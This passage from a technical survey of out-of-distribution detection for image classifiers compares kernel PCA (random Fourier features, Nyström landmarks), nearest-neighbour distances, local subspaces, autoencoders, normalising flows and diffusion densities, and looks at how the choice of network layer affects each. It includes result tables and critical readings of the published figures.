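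When $\gamma$ is very small, the exponential is almost a straight line:

$$k(a, b) \approx 1 - \gamma\lVert a \rVert^2 - \gamma\lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\gamma\, a^\top b$$

Centring removes the constant and the terms that depend on only one of the two vectors, leaving $2\gamma$ times the inner product of the centred original vectors. Kernel PCA then finds the same directions as linear PCA, with the same errors up to a constant factor. For the cosine-Gaussian kernel, this limit is PCA on the normalised vectors.

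Tan and colleagues write that a kernel that is too narrow raises more false alarms, while one that is too wide misses anomalies. False alarms rise with a narrow kernel because unseen ID inputs, like OOD inputs, look far from every training vector.

### Avoiding the kernel matrix

ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, so its kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries and fill 6.6 terabytes in single precision. Scoring an input would also require computing its kernel value with every training vector. Fang and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the Gaussian kernel's infinite-dimensional feature map with a finite-dimensional one and running ordinary PCA on the mapped features.

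#### Random Fourier features

Their 2024 detector uses random Fourier features. It draws $M$ random vectors $\omega_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with variance $2\gamma$ in every direction, and $M$ random angles $u_i$ between 0 and $2\pi$. The map is then a list of cosines:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}\, \big[\cos(\omega_1^\top h + u_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(\omega_M^\top h + u_M)\big]$$

To see why this works, multiply the entries for two vectors $a$ and $b$:

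$$2\cos(\omega^\top a + u)\cos(\omega^\top b + u) = \cos\!\big(\omega^\top (a - b)\big) + \cos\!\big(\omega^\top (a + b) + 2u\big)$$

The last term averages to zero over the random angle $u$, and the other term averages to exactly $e^{-\gamma\lVert a - b \rVert^2}$ over $\omega$. The inner product of two mapped vectors is therefore an average of $M$ random estimates of the kernel, with a standard error of at most $1/\sqrt{M}$. Fang and colleagues use $M = 4{,}096$ for a ResNet-50, so the standard error is at most 0.016.

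#### Nyström landmarks

The 2025 extension adds a detector based on the Nyström method, which describes each input by its similarity to a few training vectors called landmarks. It computes the kernel matrix for $M$ landmarks $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_M$, decomposes it as $U \Lambda U^\top$, and maps a new vector to

$$\Phi(h) = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, U^\top \big[k(h, \ell_1),\ \dots,\ k(h, \ell_M)\big]^\top$$

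Inner products between mapped landmarks equal their kernel values exactly. For other inputs, the map keeps only the part of the full mapped vector that combinations of landmarks can reproduce, so the choice of landmarks affects what information the detector receives.

Landmarks are commonly chosen at random, but Fang and colleagues use the 2,048 training images about which the classifier is least confident. These images have the highest energy in the convention used here, though the paper calls them low-energy because it defines energy without the minus sign. Such images should lie near the edge of the ID data, where random sampling places few landmarks. The paper states as a proposition, without proof, that covering the edge lets the detector use a lower threshold and reject more OOD inputs, so the support for this comes from experiments.

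#### Time and storage

Both papers report costs per input for ImageNet-1K features from a ResNet-50, leaving out the time to run the network.

| Detector | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| PCA after length normalisation | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
| Cosine-Gaussian, random features (2024 figures) | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |
| Cosine-Gaussian, random features (2025 figures) | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
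| Cosine-Gaussian, landmarks (2025 figures) | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

Both sets of figures for random features come from the same type of graphics card and the same $M$. The 2024 storage figure includes only the principal directions and the mean. The 4,096 random vectors, with 2,048 entries each, take up another 64 MiB in double precision, which matches the difference between 29 and 93 MiB. The longer time in 2025 probably includes the mapping step too, so the 2025 figures are the better guide. By those figures, random features are still about 34 times faster than the nearest-neighbour search and use less than half a percent of its storage.

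The Gaussian step multiplies the running time of PCA on normalised vectors by about 13 and the storage by about four, though both remain small in absolute terms. Choosing the kernel width is likely to take more effort than running the detector.

### How much the nonlinearity contributes

Fang and colleagues compared several kernels at the penultimate layer of the same ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, using random maps for the kernels that need approximating. The figures are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The Laplacian kernel resembles the Gaussian but sums the absolute differences between entries instead of the squared differences. The polynomial kernel adds a constant to the inner product and raises the sum to a power.

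| Kernel | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain PCA) | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Gaussian | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| Cosine | 58.4% | 83.9% |
| Cosine-polynomial | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Cosine-Laplacian | 62.5% | 80.6% |
| Cosine-Gaussian | 48.6% | 87.5% |

Replacing plain PCA with the cosine-Gaussian kernel lowers FPR95 by about 36 percentage points and raises AUROC by 30. The cosine kernel alone accounts for 26 points of each change. It normalises the features, which is a nonlinear operation, but the detector then fits an ordinary flat subspace. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing the imbalance in feature length. The curved model lowers FPR95 by about 10 more points and raises AUROC by four more.

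The 10-point reduction is an average across datasets. The Gaussian step lowered FPR95 by 17 points on iNaturalist, 13 on SUN and 10 on Places. On Textures, where the cosine kernel already reached 8.3%, FPR95 rose slightly to 9.0%.

#### Why the Gaussian kernel fails alone

The Gaussian kernel without normalisation performs at chance, with an FPR95 near 95% and an AUROC near 50%. Fang and colleagues conclude that normalisation is indispensable, but a poorly matched kernel width would produce the same numbers. Guan and colleagues' bound for ImageNet-1K features implies an average squared distance of at least 786 between two ID vectors. After normalisation, the squared distance between two ResNet-50 vectors can't exceed 2, because their entries are never negative. A width that gives normalised vectors one unit apart a kernel value of 0.37 would give typical raw vectors a value of about $e^{-786}$,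 which is effectively zero.

Neither paper lists the width used for each kernel, and the experiments that vary the width all use normalised features. A Gaussian kernel with a width suited to raw features might do much better than chance, but this is untested. The comparison therefore shows that the cosine step helps, but not that a curved model requires it.

The landmark version of this test is also inconclusive, because the 2025 extension reports two figures for the Gaussian kernel that can't both be right, an FPR95 of 38.15% and an AUROC of 35.44%. At that FPR95, about 62% of OOD inputs score higher than 95% of ID inputs, so the AUROC must be at least 58.8%.

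#### How far the approximation matters

The cosine-polynomial and cosine-Laplacian kernels did worse than the cosine kernel alone, which suggests that extra nonlinearity helps only if it has the right form. But the random maps account for part of the difference. Using landmarks instead lowered the cosine-polynomial kernel's FPR95 from 68.0% to 58.4%, level with the cosine kernel. It lowered the cosine-Laplacian kernel's from 62.5% to 54.1%, which is better than the cosine kernel, although the text of the extension still says it brings no gain. Changing the approximation can change FPR95 by as much as adding the Gaussian kernel does.

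The choice of landmarks matters even more. With the cosine-Gaussian kernel, Fang and colleagues found:

| Map | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | 48.6% | 87.5% |
| Landmarks chosen at random | 49.9% | 87.2% |
| Landmarks with the most confident predictions | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| Landmarks with the least confident predictions | 38.2% | 91.0% |

The advantage of landmarks comes from selecting them by confidence, which brings information from the logits into the detector. The extension attributes the advantage to their use of training data, but randomly chosen landmarks also use training data and do no better than random Fourier features. The curved subspace therefore explains only part of the fall from 84.4% to 38.2%. Length normalisation accounts for 26 points, the Gaussian kernel with random landmarks for about eight, and the selection of landmarks for about 12.

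With the most confident images as landmarks, FPR95 was within 0.4 points of the cosine kernel's on every OOD set. Poor landmarks can therefore cancel the benefit of the curved model even when the kernel is suitable. The good landmarks did somewhat worse on Textures, with an FPR95 of 13.2%, compared with 8.0% for the most confident images.

### What length normalisation hides

Normalisation moves every point in the circle example onto the circle, except the centre, which has no direction and so can't be normalised. The point (0.5, 0) becomes (1, 0), an ordinary ID point. Its error with the quadratic kernel was 0.53, but after normalisation any detector, including one with a Gaussian kernel, gives it the same score as (1, 0).

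For network features, the energy score can restore some of this information. Fang and colleagues combined it with the kernel error, as Guan and colleagues had done with the PCA residual. On the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, this reduced the FPR95 from 48.6% for the cosine-Gaussian error alone to 32.7%.

The same experiments show how much the Gaussian kernel adds when the detector also uses the logits. The PCA column uses Guan and colleagues' regularised error, and all figures are average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K.

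| Network and partner score | Partner alone | With PCA | With cosine | With cosine-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, energy | 58.4% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 32.7% |
| ResNet-50, ReAct | 31.4% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| MobileNet-v2, energy | 62.4% | 55.1% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| MobileNet-v2, ReAct | 48.9% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 34.7% |

With the energy score, the curved model improves on the best flat one by 14 points on the ResNet-50 and six on the MobileNet. With ReAct, the advantage over PCA shrinks to one or two points. Random Fourier features therefore improve a detector that already uses ReAct only slightly, and they add a parameter to tune. The confidence-based landmarks still help, lowering FPR95 to 15.3% on the ResNet-50 and 26.4% on the MobileNet.

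### Results on other networks

The benefit of the Gaussian step also depends on the data and training. The cosine kernel already does well on features from supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together. The table lists average FPR95 for each detector on its own.

| Training data, network | Cosine | Cosine-Gaussian, random features | Cosine-Gaussian, landmarks |
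|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, standard training | 58.4% | 48.6% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, contrastive training | 35.5% | 32.1% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard training | 37.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, contrastive training | 10.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |

With standard training, adding the Gaussian kernel through random features lowers FPR95 by about 10 points on both datasets. With contrastive training, the reduction is about three points. On CIFAR-10, the confidence-based landmarks give little or no further reduction.

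The CIFAR-10 average also includes a dataset on which the Gaussian kernel did worse. With standard training, the kernel increased FPR95 from 11.6% to 20.7% on SVHN, but reduced it from 53.7% to 21.5% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, and from 74.1% to 53.7% on Places365. A curved model can therefore be much better for some kinds of OOD input and worse for others, even with the same network.

Kernel PCA was least convincing on a vision transformer that its developers had trained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K:

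| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 41.0% | 87.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.2% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis after length normalisation | 40.3% | 91.3% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, random features | 51.3% | 87.3% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, landmarks | 41.9% | 88.9% |
| Both cosine-Gaussian scores combined | 32.2% | 88.6% |

Each kernel detector had a lower AUROC than the plain Mahalanobis distance. Combining the two kernel scores gave the best FPR95 in the comparison, and Fang and colleagues describe the combination as a new state of the art. Its AUROC was still two points below that of the plain Mahalanobis distance. On Textures, the combination had an AUROC of 78.1%, lower than random features (89.2%) or landmarks (87.0%) alone. Fang and colleagues did not report results for the cosine kernel on this network, so these results don't show whether the Gaussian step helped.

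### Learning the kernel from labelled data

Fang and colleagues found that the cosine-Gaussian detector performed worse when its width was too large or too small. The landmark version was more sensitive to the width than the version with random features. It also needed to keep more than 99% of the variance, while PCA on normalised vectors worked best at around 90%. They measured these effects on the same OOD sets they used for the benchmark, but someone building a detector for unknown inputs can't choose the width that way.

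Class labels are an alternative, because they are part of the ID training data. Fang and colleagues tried two ways of using them with the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The first selects and weights the random features so that pairs of images from the same class have high kernel values and pairs from different classes have low ones. They ran the selection on a tenth of the training data. The second trains a Gaussian process, a probabilistic classifier built on a kernel, and reuses the learned kernel parameters.

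| Map | Kernel | Length of mapped vector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Fixed | 4,096 | 48.6% | 87.5% |
| Random features | Selected with labels | 1,961 | 46.6% | 87.9% |
| Random features | Learned by Gaussian process | 2,048 | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 2,048 | 38.2% | 91.0% |
| Landmarks | Learned by Gaussian process | 2,048 | 32.3% | 92.5% |

Learning the kernel with a Gaussian process lowered FPR95 by about six points with either map, while using half as many random features. Using labels to select features helped less, but it also halved the length of the mapped vector and thus the computation needed for scoring. These results, from one network and one group of OOD sets, suggest that the hand-tuned width was not the best available and that a detector can find a better one without using any OOD data.

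## Other nonlinear models: neighbours, local subspaces, autoencoders and flows

Kernel PCA works well only when its kernel suits the features, and nobody knows the right kernel in advance. Several other nonlinear models don't need a kernel. The simplest makes no assumption about the shape of the ID data and compares each new vector with stored training vectors.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

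Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every penultimate feature vector by its length and store the results for the training set. The OOD score of a new input is its distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector:

$$s_k(h) = \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - \frac{h_{(k)}}{\lVert h_{(k)} \rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training vector to the new vector after normalisation. The score measures the density of the training data around the new vector, because a ball centred there that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ training vectors, and a smaller ball means a higher density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is ID. The proof assumes that OOD vectors are spread evenly over the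 regions where ID vectors are rare, which is unlikely to hold for the vectors of near-OOD images.

The method beat the Mahalanobis distance on the same networks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with standard training, its FPR95 averaged 29.2% over five OOD sets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis. On an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis and 58.4% for the energy score. The energy score had a higher AUROC there, however (86.2% against 84.4%).

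Length normalisation is essential here too. Without it, FPR95 on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training rose by 61 percentage points, to almost 100%. ID vectors tend to be longer than OOD vectors and therefore farther from each other, so a short OOD vector can be closer to the training data than a typical ID vector.

#### Neighbours against PCA on the same features

Sun and colleagues report that nearest neighbours did much better than PCA, with an FPR95 of 11.1% against 37.3% on a CIFAR-10 network with contrastive training. But their PCA baseline was a general outlier detector from 2003. When Fang and colleagues fitted PCA to length-normalised features from the same network, FPR95 was 10.1%, so the choice of PCA method probably explains most of the gap. The table compares average FPR95 on the networks that both teams used.

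| Training data, network | Neighbours | PCA after length normalisation | Cosine-Gaussian kernel PCA, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard training | 29.2% | 37.8% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, contrastive training | 11.1% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, standard training | 54.7% | 58.4% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, contrastive training | 38.5% | 35.5% | 32.1% |

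The nearest-neighbour method does better than the flat model by four to nine points with standard training, but slightly worse with contrastive training. Kernel PCA has the lowest FPR95 in every row.

Results on vision transformers conflict. Sun and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, and their published figures average 38.0% for nearest neighbours and 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance. Fang and colleagues tested a differently trained ViT-B/16 and found the opposite order, with 56.8% for nearest neighbours and 43.2% for Mahalanobis distance.

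#### Storing fewer neighbours

Searching the full ImageNet-1K training set requires storing 2.6 billion numbers, so it takes much more time and memory than kernel PCA. But Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training vectors works almost as well. With this sample, FPR95 was 54.3% with standard training and 39.2% with contrastive training, and the search added no measurable time to running the network. At the precision implied by Fang and colleagues' storage figure, the sample takes up about 200 MiB, roughly twice as much as kernel PCA with random features. Sampling removes most of kernel PCA's advantage in time and memory, but kernel PCA still detects more OOD inputs.

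The number of neighbours, $k$, must shrink with the training set. Sun and colleagues used $k = 1{,}000$ for the full ImageNet-1K set and $k = 10$ for the 1% sample. If a cluster of rare ID inputs contains fewer than $k$ training vectors, the $k$-th neighbour of each member lies in another cluster, so ordinary members get high OOD scores.

### Where straight-line distance misleads

Neighbour distance also doesn't account for the surface on which the training vectors lie. Fang and colleagues mention a Swiss roll, the scroll shape described earlier, as a case where Euclidean distance fails to separate ID from OOD data. They take the example from *Characterizing Submanifold Region for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), in which Li and colleagues propose using the tangent distance instead, which is the distance to a flat approximation of the nearest part of the surface.

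A calculation shows how the failure can happen. Suppose that neighbouring turns of the scroll are one unit apart, that the sheet has ten training points per unit of area, and that each turn is nearly flat over short distances. An OOD point lies in the gap, halfway between two turns. A ball of radius $s$ around an ID point, with $s$ below 1, contains about $10\pi s^2$ training points, all from the same turn. Around the OOD point, a ball with $s$ above 0.5 cuts a disc out of both turns and contains about $20\pi(s^2 - 0.25)$ points. Setting each count equal to $k$ gives the typical distance to the $k$-th neighbour:

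| Score | ID point on the sheet | OOD point in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the 5th neighbour | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Distance to the 25th neighbour | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Distance to the nearest part of the sheet | 0 | 0.50 |

With $k = 5$, the score ranks the two points correctly. With $k = 25$, the OOD point looks more familiar than the ID point, because it has neighbours on two turns. More training data allows a larger $k$. With only one training point per unit of area, the ranking is already wrong at $k = 2$.

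### Several flat pieces

Small flat pieces can approximate a curved surface. One way to fit them is to run PCA on separate clusters of training vectors, as Pröll and Hegenbart did with image patches. The score is the residual from one of these pieces, so it measures distance from the surface and does not depend on how far apart the training points are along it.

How the detector chooses a piece for each input matters, because PCA fits each piece with a plane that extends forever. In cross-section, a turn of the scroll is roughly a circle, and every point outside a circle lies on one of its tangents. A point in the gap can therefore lie exactly on the plane of a piece from an inner turn. If the detector takes the smallest residual over all pieces, that point scores zero. Choosing the piece with the nearest mean before measuring the residual avoids this error but can cause others near the edges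 of pieces.

Local subspaces have improved detection of defects in image patches by about a percentage point of AUROC, but the evidence for classifier features is weaker. For ResNet-50s trained with contrastive or similar methods, Fang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 37.3% and an AUROC of 90.8% for the tangent distance. Nearest neighbours did about as well, with 38.5% and 90.9%. A single flat subspace fitted to normalised vectors did better than both, with 35.5% and 92.2%. If these features lay on a rolled-up surface, local subspaces should have had a clear advantage.

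#### One line for each class

The smallest possible piece is a line. Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, represent each class $c$ by a line through the origin. Its direction $v_c$ is the first singular vector of the uncentred feature vectors of that class. The score is the angle to the nearest line:

$$\phi(h) = \min_c \arccos \frac{|v_c^\top h|}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

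The length of $h$ has no effect on this angle. The argument for using lines is that they take up no volume, so a random high-dimensional vector will almost never fall on one. But real OOD vectors are not random, and a network may well map an unfamiliar image close to a class line.

An ordinary network also does not place its classes on lines, so Zaeemzadeh and colleagues train a new one that does. They fix one direction per class, all perpendicular to each other, and train the network to align each image's features with the direction of its class. At test time they run the network 50 times with slightly different random weights and estimate the probability that the angle is below a threshold. They tested each part of the method on a WideResNet, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures as OOD data:

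| Training | AUROC, one run | AUROC, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| One line per class | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| One line per class, all perpendicular | 95.9% | 98.5% |

The softmax baseline reached 91.0% with the same architecture. More than half of the total gain over softmax therefore comes from applying the angle score to an ordinary network. Special training adds less than one percentage point unless the detector also runs the network many times, and the training lowers classification accuracy from 96.0% to 95.4%.

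A line cannot represent variation in direction within a class, which may limit the method on more varied data. Zaeemzadeh and colleagues trained on 25 human action classes from the HMDB51 video dataset and used the other 26 as OOD data. The method's AUROC was 61.9%, compared with 59.7% for softmax, but its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 84.5% compared with 82.0%.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder fits one continuous surface instead of separate pieces. An encoder $E$ compresses the feature vector $h$ into a code of $q$ numbers, and a decoder $D$ expands the code back to full length. Training minimises the average reconstruction error $\lVert h - D(E(h)) \rVert^2$ over the ID vectors, and a new vector's reconstruction error is its OOD score.

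PCA is the special case in which both parts are linear. The reconstruction then has the form

$$\hat h = \mu + BA(h - \mu)$$

where $A$ has $q$ rows and $B$ has $q$ columns. The product $BA$ has rank $q$ at most, and PCA achieves the smallest average squared error possible at that rank. A fully trained linear autoencoder therefore gives the same residuals as PCA, although its codes may be mixtures of the PCA coordinates. Adding nonlinear layers to the decoder lets it trace a curved surface.

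This flexibility can make detection worse, because training penalises poor reconstruction of ID vectors but not good reconstruction of other vectors. If the code is as long as the feature vector, the autoencoder can learn to copy every input. A shorter code does not always prevent this. Suppose the features have two entries and the code has one. A linear decoder can only produce points on a straight line, but a nonlinear one can produce a curve that goes back and forth across a unit square in 100 evenly spaced parallel passes. Every point in the square is then within 0.005 of the curve, so the autoencoder can reconstruct OOD vectors there as well as ID vectors.

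Autoencoders, like PCA, can miss short OOD vectors, because short vectors tend to have small reconstruction errors. If all layers are linear or ReLU layers without bias terms, halving the input halves the output, so the squared error falls to a quarter. Normalising the vectors before training removes this effect.

Di Salvo and colleagues' results on medical images, described earlier, show that a curved surface alone is not enough to outperform PCA. Their autoencoder did better only when they scored its residual by Mahalanobis distance instead of plain length.

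Sample outliers can supply the missing penalty. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this with two flat subspaces, one fitted to ID features ($U_{\text{in}}$) and one to the features of auxiliary outliers ($U_{\text{aux}}$). Training minimises each group's reconstruction error on its own subspace, along with a penalty for overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{aux}} \rVert_F^2$$

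The penalty is the sum of the squared inner products between the directions of the two subspaces, so it is zero when the subspaces are perpendicular. In that case, an outlier within $U_{\text{aux}}$ has no component in $U_{\text{in}}$, and its whole length counts as residual. A similar penalty could constrain an autoencoder, but it would help only with OOD inputs that resemble the sample outliers.

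### Flows and diffusion models

A normalising flow estimates the density of the ID features directly. It learns an invertible function $f$ that turns feature vectors into Gaussian noise, and computes the density of a new vector as

$$\log p(h) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(f(h)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h} \right|$$

The first term is the density of the transformed vector under the Gaussian, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or shrinks the space around $h$. The OOD score is $-\log p(h)$. Because $f$ is continuous and invertible, it cannot split the Gaussian into fully separate clusters. Thin bridges of density remain between classes, and the detector can miss OOD vectors that fall there.

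A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. It also defines a gradual path from each feature vector to noise, which allows the same kind of density calculation. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on the 768-entry feature vectors of three vision transformers trained without labels (MAE, DINO and DINOv2). They compared it with nearest neighbours and the PCA residual on the same features. The ID data was ImageNet-1K, and the OOD sets were OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, which they treat as near OOD.

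| Network | Neighbours, AUROC / FPR95 | PCA residual, AUROC / FPR95 | Diffusion density, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 66.6% / 77.4% | 65.5% / 76.7% | 63.8% / 80.2% |
| DINO | 87.3% / 58.2% | 90.0% / 44.3% | 87.2% / 56.7% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% / 30.5% | 92.2% / 35.3% | 93.2% / 32.2% |

The flat model is the best on DINO, where its FPR95 is 12 points lower than the diffusion model's. On DINOv2 both nonlinear models do slightly better, mainly because of ImageNet-O, where nearest neighbours reach an AUROC of 86.7%, diffusion 86.0% and the flat model's PCA residual 83.2%. None of the detectors works well on MAE. The diffusion model's best average AUROC is less than 0.1 points higher than that of nearest neighbours, which require no training.

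The diffusion model took only about 12 minutes to train on one graphics card, and it then scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. It is more complicated to build than PCA, however, because it uses 12 blocks of layers and a numerical solver to compute the path to noise.

#### Why high density need not mean familiar

The point where a distribution has its highest density can be very different from a typical sample. In a standard Gaussian with 768 dimensions, almost all samples lie about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ units from the centre. The density at the centre is $e^{384}$ times higher than at that distance, but samples practically never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. An OOD input whose feature vector lies there would have a higher density than any training image. A detector would catch it by flagging unusually high densities as well as low ones.

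Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a feature $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If we replace $x$ with $\log x$, the data contain the same information, but points where $x$ is near 1 now have a higher density than points where $x$ is near 0.

Ding and colleagues argue that earlier failures came from modelling pixels, where background and low-level properties such as colour dominate the density. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. When they trained one on the penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-18 instead, CIFAR-10 images received the higher likelihood. Using features reduces the influence of irrelevant detail, but the problems with volume and coordinates remain.

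#### Denoising error

A diffusion model can also provide a score without computing a density. The detector passes a feature vector through the denoiser and measures how far the output is from the input. If the ID features are Gaussian and the model expects noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the ideal denoiser has an exact formula. In terms of the PCA coordinates $t_j$ and variances $\lambda_j$, the squared distance is

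$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_j + \sigma^2} \right)^2 t_j^2$$

This is a PCA residual with a gradual cut-off. For variances of 9, 4 and 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.4, the factors in brackets are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.91. The score therefore includes little of the first two directions and most of the third, much like the residual from PCA with two directions retained. The denoiser can improve on PCA only when the ID features are not Gaussian. Its noise level has to suit the data, as does the number of directions in PCA.

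### Storage, speed and shape

The table gives storage for 2,048-entry features from an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, except for the diffusion model, which Ding and colleagues timed on 768-entry features. The number of flat pieces and the autoencoder's layers are example settings. The times exclude running the network and come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Model | Stored values | Time per input | Can represent | Cannot represent |
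|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA after length normalisation | 2.9 million | 0.035 ms | One flat subspace | Curves, or gaps between clusters |
| Neighbours, all training vectors | 2.6 billion | 15.6 ms | Any shape with enough samples | The surface between widely spaced samples |
| Neighbours, 1% sample | 26 million | Under 0.01 ms | Any shape, more coarsely | Clusters with few sampled vectors |
| 128 flat pieces with 20 directions each | 5.5 million | Grows with the number of pieces | Gentle curves and separate clusters | Sharp bends within a piece |
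| One line per class | 2.0 million | 1,000 inner products | The main direction of each class | Other variation within a class |
| Autoencoder with layers of 512, 64 and 512 units | 2.2 million | One pass through a small network | A connected curved surface | Separate clusters with nothing between them |
| Diffusion model | Weights of a 12-block network | 0.67 ms | Densities of many shapes | The difference between a dense point and a typical one |

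## Choosing the layer, or combining several

Most of the detectors described so far use the penultimate layer, but a subspace model can use any layer. The layer can matter more than the choice between a flat and a curved model. In 2020, Ndiour and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The PCA residual detected SVHN well at the last layer they tested but did slightly worse than chance at the middle one.

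### What later layers lose

Let $h^{(l)}$ be the feature vector at layer $l$. In a simple chain of layers, each vector depends only on the one before it:

$$h^{(l+1)} = f_{l+1}(h^{(l)})$$

If two inputs have the same vector at layer $l$, they also have the same vector at every later layer, so no detector at those layers can tell them apart. ReLU layers often merge vectors. For example, they turn both (−1, 2) and (−5, 2) into (0, 2), so if one came from an ID image and the other from an OOD image, a detector at a later layer can't distinguish the two images.

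Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers. In these networks, the argument holds only between points that all the information passes through, such as the ends of ResNet blocks.

Early layers contain all the information about the input that late layers do. A detector could compute any late-layer score from early features by running the remaining layers first, so the best possible detector at an early layer is at least as good as the best possible detector at a later one.

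Practical detectors fall well short of this ideal because they are fitted only to ID data, which isn't enough to determine which differences matter. Suppose an early layer has one feature that depends on lighting, with an ID standard deviation of 10, and another that depends on shape, with a standard deviation of 1. OOD images have ordinary lighting, but their shape feature is 5 away from the ID mean. The typical distance from the ID mean is about 10 for ID images and 11 for OOD images, so plain distance barely separates them. If a later layer removes the lighting feature, the typical distances become about 1 and 5.

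PCA could handle this example by keeping the lighting direction in its subspace. It works less well when irrelevant variation covers nearly every direction, as may happen at the middle layer of the ResNet-18, where few directions are left for the residual.

Average pooling also makes early layers less useful, because it discards the positions of edges and colours. Two images with the same edges in different arrangements can have identical pooled vectors at an early layer. Later layers receive the unpooled feature grid, so they can still respond to the shapes the edges form.

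### PCA and kernel PCA at each layer

Ndiour and colleagues compared the two subspace models at evenly spaced layers of three networks: a ResNet-20 with 0.27 million weights, a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million, and a Wide-ResNet (which has more channels per layer) with 36.5 million. They fitted a separate subspace to each class. For kernel PCA, they used the pre-image error with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel.

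The table lists AUROC in per cent. The first OOD set is SVHN for the two CIFAR networks and CIFAR-10 for the network trained on SVHN.

| Training data, network | Layer | First OOD set, PCA | First OOD set, kernel PCA | LSUN, PCA | LSUN, kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Latest | 96.7 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| | Middle | 48.5 | 92.4 | 65.2 | 87.0 |
| | Earliest | 77.2 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 99.0 |
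| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | Latest | 76.8 | 75.8 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| | Second latest | 79.3 | 75.9 | 97.1 | 91.5 |
| | Second earliest | 93.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| | Earliest | 93.1 | 93.4 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | Latest | 96.0 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| | Middle | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| | Earliest | 85.2 | 93.7 | 90.1 | 93.5 |

The original papers number layers backwards, so layer 0 is the latest layer and "deeper" means closer to the input. The 2020 paper covers four Wide-ResNet layers. In their 2022 paper, Ndiour and colleagues dropped layer 0 and renumbered layers 3, 2 and 1 as 2, 1 and 0, so the "layer 0" results for CIFAR-100 in the two papers come from different layers.

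Three of PCA's six wins at the latest layer count as ties under the paper's rule, which treats two results as tied if they differ by at most half a point on both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Kernel PCA does better in 10 of the 14 comparisons at earlier layers, but its advantage varies widely. On the ResNet-18 it gains 4 to 44 points. On the Wide-ResNet it gains 2.6 points in one case, loses 3.4 and 5.6 points in two others, and makes almost no difference in the other three. The Wide-ResNet is the largest of the three networks, so these results don't support a general rule that early layers need a nonlinear model.

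Ndiour and colleagues attribute the overall trend to the shape of the features. They expect late-layer features to be close to Gaussian, which suits PCA, while early-layer features may have a more complex, nonlinear structure. However, they did not measure curvature at each layer, and the Wide-ResNet results fit the explanation poorly.

#### How much of the gain comes from curvature

Another possible cause of the largest gains is that kernel PCA can detect OOD vectors that lie in the flat subspace but far from the training data, which the PCA residual misses. A pre-image that averages nearby training vectors stays close to the data, so these OOD vectors are far from their pre-images.

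A flat model can also detect these vectors if it measures distance inside the subspace. Ndiour and colleagues tested such a score in the same experiments, by fitting a Gaussian to each class within the PCA subspace. The AUROC results for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 were:

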